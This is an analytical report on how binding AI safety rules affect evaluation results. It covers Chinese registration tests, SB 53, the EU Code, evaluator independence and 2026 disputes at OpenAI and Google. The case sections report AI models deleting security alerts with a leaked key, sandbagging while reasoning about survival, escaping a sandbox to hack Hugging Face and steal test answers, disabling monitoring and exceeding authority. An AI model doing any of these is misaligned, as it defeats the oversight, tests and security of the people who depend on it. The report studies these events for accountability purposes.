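China has the closest existing equivalent to licensing. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company with a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. A test result therefore helps decide whether the company can enter the market, which is a much stronger incentive than SB 53's fines.

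China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept the same basic design. The table gives the minimum requirements in the 2024 document.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
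| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A company could pass the second-to-last test by training its model to refuse anything sensitive, but the model would then fail the last one. American and European rules don't require a paired test like this, though it would make crude tuning easier to spot.

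The company writes the questions and either runs the tests itself or hires someone to do so. The regulator's provincial office then reviews the application and can question the model directly. These rules set requirements for both the method and the result, but leave the developer in control of much of the method. A borderline service can also pass by chance. One that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time would pass a single test of 1,000 questions about one time in six, and a company that could repeat the test privately would have a much better chance.

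The content test covers 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations. It is not designed to measure whether a model could help an expert build a biological weapon or could evade its developer's control. The Future of Life Institute gave all three Chinese developers in its index an F for risk assessment. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud had published its own safety framework, so the index's reviewers attributed their safety-framework ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

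No independent study appears to have retested registered services with questions like those in the standard and compared the scores with those in the companies' applications. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported that one of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting past refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek's registration tests were accurate, because CAISI ran downloaded copies without any filters the registered service adds, and it measured resistance to attack, while the Chinese tests mostly use direct questions. The US government also has an interest in how American companies compare with Chinese rivals.

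### Who pays evaluators, and on what terms

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68 percent of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. These findings cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in AI similar to Gujarat's old system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors. AI companies usually invite or pay for outside testing, and they largely decide what to test, who tests it and what to publish. The paper proposes separating the people who pay from the people who evaluate. All four authors work for organisations that are involved in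 AI evaluation and could gain from rules that guarantee evaluators an income and extend their work beyond frontier models.

Access affects how thoroughly an outside team can test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Co-author Stephen Casper also led the Belfer study, and both works argue for stronger rights for outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Even an honest evaluator with a few days and no access to the model without its safeguards may therefore fail to draw out its full capabilities and report too low a score.

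*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for a formal auditing system, says that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment, and that system cards often leave out details of the method. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to the version and setting that the evaluator examined, which would prevent a company from using an old outside test as evidence about a new model.

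Developers describe outside testing in more favourable terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the largest developers, says third-party assessments can build confidence in safety claims "where appropriate". OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), says these assessments provide additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Both describe outside testing as a supplement to the developer's own assessment. Developers have legitimate reasons to limit testers' access, including protecting trade secrets and preventing leaks of a working method for misuse, but the same limits let them avoid unwelcome findings.

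Critics point out that evaluators have interests too. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, warns that evaluation organisations benefit from laws that require evaluations, and favours separating their technical work from the political argument over where to use it. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and says that these organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but are not. Its author has worked with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and objects that evaluations take the burden of proof off the companies.

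An evaluator's right to publish may matter more than whether the developer pays them. Kalkar and colleagues say that even evaluators who are not paid by the developer can face limits on what they report. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Disagreements over publication have already arisen. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

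A developer's right to block publication could distort the public record even if it changes no results. Suppose outsiders complete ten evaluations and three find a serious problem. If developers keep two of those three private, the public sees one problem in eight evaluations, or about 13 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. Surveys of published reports, including the Belfer study, would have the same error. A binding commitment could increase the distortion if companies feared that a published finding would support a lawsuit, but no survey appears to have compared evaluators' contracts before and after SB 53.

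According to Kalkar and colleagues, California passed SB 813 in September 2026, allowing the state to certify evaluators that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to hire a certified evaluator, so they could still choose an uncertified one, or none at all, unless another law required an audit.

### Models, tests and rules changed together

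Comparing the 75 system cards from before and after 1 January 2026 could show how disclosure changed, but it would not isolate the effect of SB 53, because other events that year could also have made system cards more cautious. In April, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. In June, the US government temporarily suspended the public release of a related model. The agents' break-ins came next, followed by EU enforcement in August and the promises of embedded evaluators in September.

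Tests can also become less reliable for reasons unrelated to commitments. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. If a 2026 result understates a model's danger more than a 2024 result did, this may be because the newer model works for hours with many software tools and is harder to test.

There is also no good comparison group. SB 53 took effect on the same day for every large developer it covered, and these developers differ from smaller ones in their budgets, models and the attention they attract. Chinese developers have their own binding rules, and most publish too little about dangerous capabilities to serve as a control.

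Developers could disclose more while their results become less accurate. If a developer responded to SB 53 by describing every test in detail, but also began to report only the lowest result from several runs, a survey that scored only the developer's documents would show an improvement.

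## Four AI cases under safety rules

Four episodes from 2026, three at OpenAI and one at Google, give a closer view of how developers reached particular results and what they did when those results were unwelcome, which document counts can't show. All four happened after SB 53 took effect, so none allows a direct comparison with earlier results. Three became known as disputes because critics objected, and cases that come to light this way probably overstate how often things go wrong.

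### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two risk levels that trigger extra safeguards, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this area. The company wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

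OpenAI relied mainly on three tests. It considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High classification, because the tests are easier than attacks on real, defended networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
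| CVE-Bench | Exploit real flaws in web applications consistently | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out complete attacks on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The three-percentage-point improvement on CVE-Bench is tiny. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the improvement amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. Most of the evidence that the new model was more dangerous came from the Cyber Range.

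Some of OpenAI's scoring rules make its models look more dangerous. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so a model with only a 10 percent chance on each attempt would usually pass:

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81 percent

In biology, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model can't score low by declining to answer. OpenAI's scoring of one Cyber Range scenario lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's result. The model found a key that OpenAI had left in a log by mistake, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed, and the system card lists the scenario as a failure. Counting the first attempt would have raised the result to 13 of 15. Either choice is defensible, since OpenAI itself called the model's method realistic.

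The security company Irregular also tested the model, with mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86 percent against 68), slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72 against 75), and about the same at evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in a separate multi-stage attack test. A developer that wanted to avoid a High classification could have cited these results. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, though the added burden may have been modest, because it can still sell a High model that has the required safeguards.

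The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. According to the complaint, the framework required OpenAI to protect against a model rated High deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have done so (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

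OpenAI answered that the critics had misread the framework. In the system card, it wrote that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards for internal use only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said the model had not shown this autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

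Both sides accepted the High classification but disagreed about what it required OpenAI to do. Under OpenAI's reading, that depended on a different result, for long-range autonomy, where the evidence was much weaker. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this capability and was relying on substitutes such as TerminalBench.

OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that ability out, but it omitted the safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy. Yet it took the Cyber Range results as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy, and US government testers at CAISI saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. Neither observation proves that the model had the autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but together they would have made it hard to rule out.

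Critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

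When a developer explains its rule in the same document as the result, readers cannot tell whether the explanation would have been the same if the model had scored differently. A similar problem arises when a researcher chooses a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. SB 53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to prefer the narrower reading, but the company would have had commercial reasons even without the law, and careless drafting could explain the whole episode. Internal documents from before the test could help distinguish between these explanations.

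The system card also includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Earlier experiments had generally given the model an instruction or a motive, but GPT-5.3-Codex underperformed even without being given a goal that would explain it. The system card gives no rate for this behaviour and does not connect it to any law, so the finding is evidence that a commercial model can underperform to avoid restrictions, but not that SB 53 causes it to.

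In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the complaint. It later sued OpenAI over a different incident.

### The evaluation behind Gemini Deep Think

A week after OpenAI published its system card, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework, which Gallagher quotes in a piece for the Midas Project, to run an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

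Google's spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

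The timing makes that inference plausible but doesn't prove it. Google could have used similar methods to improve two different systems, and a model can score much higher on puzzles if it has more time to reason. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure weapons knowledge or hacking, so a large gain on it doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain in dangerous abilities.

Google's first answer may be right about the model, but if a new way of running Gemini 3 Pro more than doubled its puzzle score, the original safety tests may also have understated its dangerous abilities. The second answer addresses this concern if the additional evaluations were thorough, but the spokesperson gave outsiders no scores or methods to check.

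Part of the disagreement was about whether Google only had to run new tests or also had to publish them. Under SB 53, each developer's framework sets out when a modified model needs a new report, so Google's legal duty may have depended on Google's own judgement.

The complaint is that Google used an accurate score for the wrong system. Nobody has alleged that the score was false. As a hypothetical example, suppose Google had measured a dangerous ability at 30 percent in Gemini 3 Pro, and the new Deep Think raised it to 45 percent. A reader who relied on the old evaluation would underestimate the ability by 15 percentage points, even though Google had reported the older model's score correctly.

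The episode would count as influence only if SB 53 had led Google to skip or withhold an evaluation it would otherwise have published, and there is no public evidence of that. Competition between developers, or a sincere belief that a new mode is not a new model, would explain the episode equally well. Google could settle much of the dispute by disclosing which model version Deep Think used and the dates and results of the additional tests.

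### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Later in 2026, OpenAI faced a dispute over whether an incident could show that a model had crossed a threshold. On 21 July, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system took part. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

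OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 as High, but critics now argued that at least one of the models was Critical. Under the framework, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so that classification could have been much more disruptive for the company than High.

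Calvin said the internal model appeared to meet the Critical definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition. But he said its reference to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the agents had used. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

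The hack avoided one weakness of ordinary testing because the agents actually broke into another company. But the definition concerns what a model can do against many hardened systems or with a novel strategy, and a single break-in doesn't fully establish either. The attack could therefore be alarming evidence of danger and still not meet the written threshold.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. The designation does not settle whether the models in the July attack had already met the definition.

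The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the critics made their claims and before OpenAI's first public statement about Astra. This timing does not show that European law changed the company's answer. The hack had given OpenAI new evidence and a strong reason to look again, the company was conducting a review, and Astra may have been more capable than the models used in July. Any of these could have led OpenAI to make the same statements on the same dates.

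The designation is evidence against the view that companies deny dangerous results when admitting them would have burdensome consequences. It is weaker evidence against the view that companies delay admitting them, because it came six weeks after the hack was disclosed. If one of the July models had already been Critical, a slow decision would have postponed the duty to halt development, which a low score would have avoided entirely. But a careful review also takes time, so the delay alone is weak evidence of reluctance.

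Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, gives more direct evidence of the pressure. Under that framework, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky said he didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The framework was a voluntary promise, so the pressure can exist without a legal penalty. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it could not meet its safety thresholds.

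xAI provides an example from before SB 53. In August 2025, it published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent. Theory predicts scores just under a limit when crossing it is costly, but a single score there could also come from chance, or from genuine work to make the model more honest.

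A legal commitment also gives developers a reason to choose which promises it covers. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, with fewer firm duties than its main safety policy. Results that trigger a duty under the main policy might therefore have no legal consequence. It can be unclear, even to close observers, whether a developer's framework is binding. In her February article, Nolan treats OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under SB 53, but in her July article she calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. In February, OpenAI defended itself by disputing what the framework meant and said it was complying with SB 53.

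### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October. The concern was the model's behaviour, whereas the Critical designation for GPT-6 Astra was about its hacking ability.

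OpenAI gave up a planned launch after its model failed tests, at a time when SB 53 was in force, the AI Office could impose fines, and California was investigating the Hugging Face hack. This suggests that binding rules don't make developers suppress every bad result. If they did, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to repeat the tests until the model passed, or to describe the failures more mildly and release it anyway.

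The rules may have contributed to that decision, since releasing a model after a bad internal result could look reckless in a later lawsuit. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Another incident would have damaged its reputation, and customers have little use for an agent that ignores its instructions. The company may also have judged the release unsafe. The report doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

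A model that exceeds its authority can harm its developer and customers, so the developer has a commercial interest in finding the fault. But a model with dangerous expertise in biology or hacking may be more useful to ordinary customers than a weaker one. OpenAI's response to poor behaviour is therefore only weak evidence of how it would treat an unwelcome capability result.

A single counterexample is also weak evidence about how common suppression is. If a company buried nine out of ten bad results, the tenth could still become public and would look just like this case. Outsiders would need to know how many bad results the company had found in total.

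Shelving models can make the published record look better than the full test results. Suppose a developer tests ten models, finds serious faults in three, and shelves two of those. If it publishes system cards only for the models it releases, readers will see faults in one model out of eight, or about 13 percent, although the tests found faults in 30 percent. The developer would have acted responsibly and reported every released model accurately. A researcher comparing system cards from before and after a commitment would need to count the shelved models too, because a rule that encouraged more shelving would improve the average published result without improving the models as they came out of training.

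### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's own disclosures

California's investigation of the Hugging Face hack led to a broader inquiry. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the attorney general's office announced that it had demanded more information about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

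According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing created a public nuisance. That article does not mention SB 53 or the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and neither does the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) or the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit therefore does not appear to test whether OpenAI read its own framework correctly in February.

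SB 53 may not have covered the hack, according to the headline of *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The article's summary adds that state senator Scott Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Earlier, in October 2025, while OpenAI was changing its corporate structure, the attorney general's office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions from the company, including a commitment to make safety a priority.

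The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But giving up profits or changing how it develops models could cost OpenAI much more than either fine.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. The complaint cites the company's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, IBTimes UK reports. That figure is a count of incidents OpenAI reported, not of confirmed attacks on outsiders. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also relied on OpenAI's October report that internal agents could disable monitoring, and on a later research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

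Other developers might report less if they conclude that publishing bad results gives prosecutors material for a lawsuit. But silence may not protect them, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and his office complains that the company has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, has strengthened its safeguards, and is being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case's effect on later disclosures may depend on whether the court treats OpenAI's published findings as evidence of good faith or mainly as evidence of what the company knew. The court has not yet ruled on either claim.

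## How to date a result and separate before from after

A researcher comparing results from before and after a commitment first has to decide which results belong on which side. This is hard because a rule takes effect in stages and a test result can take months to produce. For example, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. That statement came either before or after the EU AI Act's rules took effect, depending on the dates one chooses.

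### The dates of a rule and of a result

| Date | What changes at that point |
|---|---|
| Rule announced | Developers can start to prepare, or hurry a release |
| Rule signed | Developers know the rule is coming; a company that signs a code accepts its terms |
| Rule in force | The duties apply, sometimes in stages |
| Rule enforceable | A breach can bring a penalty |
| Training data cutoff | The model learns nothing from text published later |
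| Snapshot saved | Later safety work cannot change this version of the model |
| Test designed | The developer has chosen the questions and the scoring |
| Test run | The developer knows the score |
| Report published | The developer has decided what to disclose |

Which date to use depends on how the commitment might have changed the result. If developers might be leaving out bad results, the publication date matters most, because by then they have chosen what to disclose. If they might be repeating a test until the model passes, the researcher needs the date of each run. If models might underperform because they read about the law in training, the training data cutoff matters, because a model can't have read about the law if its data ends before anyone wrote about it.

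OpenAI made its statement about Astra five days after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Five days is little time to test a model and agree on a public statement, so OpenAI probably ran at least some of the tests in July.

| Date chosen for the AI Act | Statement dated by publication | Statement dated by the tests behind it |
|---|---|---|
| In force, August 2024 | After | After |
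| Duties apply, 2 August 2025 | After | After |
| Enforceable, 2 August 2026 | After | Probably before |
| First formal requests to developers, late August 2026 | Before | Before |

A rule can also take effect on different dates for different models. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer that publishes results for an old and a new model on the same day in 2026 may therefore have to meet the Act's requirements for only the new one. This allows a comparison within a single company, similar to the one between German bank loans that already affected capital requirements and those that didn't yet. However, the older model would usually be less capable, and its developer has little reason to keep publishing tests of it.

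### Anticipation effects

Developers can change their behaviour before a rule takes effect because they expect it, as European carmakers did. Borak (2026) reported on 31 July, in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were preparing for enforcement. The AI Office had been holding technical discussions with developers about compliance since the previous year. The European Commission wrote that, in one important way, "nothing changes in August", because those discussions would continue.

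A rule can look less effective than it was if developers start preparing for it before it becomes enforceable. Suppose a developer's models comply with 20 percent of harmful requests before it starts preparing, 14 percent while it prepares, and 10 percent once the rule is enforceable. The full effect is 10 percentage points. If half of the results counted as "before" come from the preparation period, the "before" average is 17 percent, and the rule seems to have lowered the rate by only 7 points.

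The timing of releases can also make a rule look more effective. The extra two years for existing models gave developers a reason to release a risky model in July 2025 rather than in August. If several had done so, risky models would have moved from the after-group to the before-group, and the average result would have improved between the two groups even though nobody had changed a model or a test.

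Researchers can reduce both problems by excluding results from a period before the rule takes effect. For SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a narrow window would start when the governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and a wide one would start when it was introduced on 7 January 2025. The narrow window probably keeps some earlier results that the law had already affected. The wide window probably discards some unaffected results, because developers could not be sure in January that the bill would pass.

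Widening the window also leaves more time for unrelated changes. If models were improving by 1 point a month anyway, moving from the three-month window to the twelve-month one would add about 9 points that the law did not cause. If the wider window gives a different estimate, the difference could reflect anticipation, ordinary progress or both. Researchers should choose their windows before they see the results and report every one they tried, because otherwise they can pick the window that gives the answer they prefer.

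No window works well for the AI Act as a whole. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so excluding all results since the proposal would leave almost no frontier models in the before-group.

A shorter gap after the start date is also useful, because reports published in the first weeks may rest on tests the developer ran earlier. Developers may also respond more strongly once they have seen how a regulator uses its powers, so results from the first few months might understate the eventual effect.

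### Old and new models on old and new tests

Even when the dates are clear, the results from before and after a commitment usually come from different models, and often from different tests. To separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the test, someone has to run both models on both tests. The table gives invented rates of compliance with harmful requests.

| | Old test | New test |
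|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 8% |
| New model | 6% | 3% |

The developer would have published only the 12 percent and the 3 percent, an apparent fall of 9 points. There are two ways to divide that fall:

Test changed first: 12 → 8 → 3, so 4 points come from the test and 5 from the model
Model changed first: 12 → 6 → 3, so 6 points come from the model and 3 from the test

The two orders give different results because switching to the new test lowers the old model's rate by 4 points but the new model's by 3. Neither order is more correct, so a researcher can report that the change of model accounts for 5 to 6 points and the change of test for 3 to 4.

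In relative terms, the new model complies 50 percent less often than the old one on the old test and about 60 percent less often on the new test. The developer might have tuned the new model to the new test, but a difference this small could easily be chance. If each of the four rates came from 500 separate requests, the one-point difference between the two orders would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The overall fall of 9 points would have a standard error of only about 1.6 points, so it would be much too large to attribute to chance.

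Some of the 5 or 6 points that come from the model may reflect tuning to requests like those in the tests rather than an improvement in safety, and only a held-out test would detect that. The developer may have replaced the old test only because it was out of date, so the 3 or 4 points that come from the test are not necessarily a sign of influence.

"Test" here means everything except the model, including the questions, the number of attempts, the software tools and the scoring. If a developer changed the model, the questions and the scoring, separating the effects of the three changes would take eight combinations of old and new versions instead of four. The EU's Code of Practice requires part of this work, because a signatory's report on a model must describe how scores compare across versions of that model and across evaluation settings. That helps show how much the settings matter, but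 a comparison with the developer's previous model would be more useful here.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Another approach is to compare companies that signed a commitment with those that did not. If signatories' rate of harmful compliance fell by 9 points and non-signatories' fell by 6 over the same period, signing might explain the 3-point difference. This inference is valid only if both groups would have improved equally had nobody signed.

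Signing the EU Code was voluntary, but almost all the frontier developers outside China signed it, which leaves few non-signatories for comparison. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the Code's copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI counts as a signatory here because that chapter contains the rules on safety evaluations. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were on the list when more than 25 firms had signed.

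Meta is the only one of these eight developers that did not sign. Suppose its results improved less than those of all seven signatories. If signing made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance (12.5 percent) of Meta coming last. A comparison based only on ranking therefore could not meet the usual 5 percent standard of significance, even if Meta did come last.

Adding three Chinese developers would make four non-signatories out of eleven companies. The chance that all four took the bottom four places by luck would be only 1 in 330, but the comparison would not be much more informative. Chinese companies work under different rules and in a different market, so a significant difference between the groups could have many explanations besides the Code.

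The companies' reasons for signing or refusing also complicate comparisons between them. In a statement reproduced by the law firm UGGC Avocats, Meta executive Joel Kaplan wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Companies that already tested in roughly the way the Code required had less to lose by signing, so their results might have differed from Meta's even if they had not signed.

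Meta still has to comply with the AI Act (Euronews, 2025), so comparing it with the signatories would measure the effect of signing the Code, not of regulation. Signing might even reduce the pressure on a company. Signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and UGGC Avocats says the Commission had announced stricter checks for companies that did not sign. If regulatory pressure distorts results, Meta's could therefore be more distorted than the signatories'.

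It can even be hard to tell who had signed at a given time. The European Commission's list gives no signing dates, and its contents have changed. One copy names 21 companies besides xAI, while another from the Commission names 28. Both include the large developers, but a study that included smaller companies would need dated copies.

### Records that can date a result

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
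|---|---|---|
| Saved snapshot | How that version of the model behaves when someone tests it again | That the developer tested or released the same version |
| Test log | What the model did in a particular run, with which settings | That there were no other runs |
| Plan registered in advance | What the developer intended to test and how it would judge the score | That the test was a good one, or that the developer had not already tried it |
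| Cryptographic timestamp | That a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since | That its contents are true or complete |

To let an evaluator repeat an old test, the developer has to save the test software along with the snapshot. It also has to save the model's instructions, tools and any filters around it, because these affect the model's behaviour too. The crossed comparison above requires all of this for both the old and the new model.

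Writing an evaluation plan in advance is like registering a medical trial. To be useful, the plan has to specify the model snapshot, the questions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold. It should also specify what will follow from each result. If OpenAI had registered such a plan for GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could have checked whether the company already required safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy before it knew the scores.

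A cryptographic timestamp lets a developer date a file without revealing its contents, which helps when the file contains questions about weapons. The developer computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, and sends it to an independent service, which signs the hash together with the date. When the developer later shows the file to a regulator, the regulator can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the signed one.

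A timestamp shows only the latest date the developer could have made the file. A log stamped on 20 March might record a test from January. The log can rule this out only if it contains something nobody could have known in January. For example, a regulator could publish a random number on 10 March and require the developer to use it to select the test questions. If the log contains the questions that the number selects, the developer must have run the test between 10 and 20 March.

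Timestamps do not prevent selective disclosure. A developer could timestamp ten plans with ten different thresholds and later reveal only the one whose threshold its model met. A public register that numbered each developer's plans would reduce this problem, because outsiders could see that nine were missing even if they could not read them.

These records may not show why the developer made a given choice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers often present judgement calls as technical matters. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes when it measured the model's abilities. Deciding when to stop testing is also a judgement call. A log can record the date of the last run without showing whether the team stopped because it had finished its plan or because it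 liked the score.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, and that developers describe what they decided at each one. If the list stayed the same for several years, researchers could track how those decisions changed after a commitment. Developers would still write the descriptions themselves, so the descriptions would be more useful alongside logs than as a replacement for them.

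### What the EU Code and SB 53 require developers to keep

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The transparency chapter sets the same period for general documentation of the model, including its training process and data, according to the law firm Freshfields. Signatories must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

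The signatory's report to the AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's major risks. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test involved, but not to check a score. If a model complied with 12 percent of harmful requests, all five samples would be refusals about half the time:

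0.88⁵ ≈ 53 percent

When a signatory updates its framework or its report on a model, it must add a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. Developers submit these documents through EU SEND, an official platform that the European Commission says protects their integrity and authenticity. The AI Office therefore has its own copy, and a developer could not quietly replace an old threshold in it.

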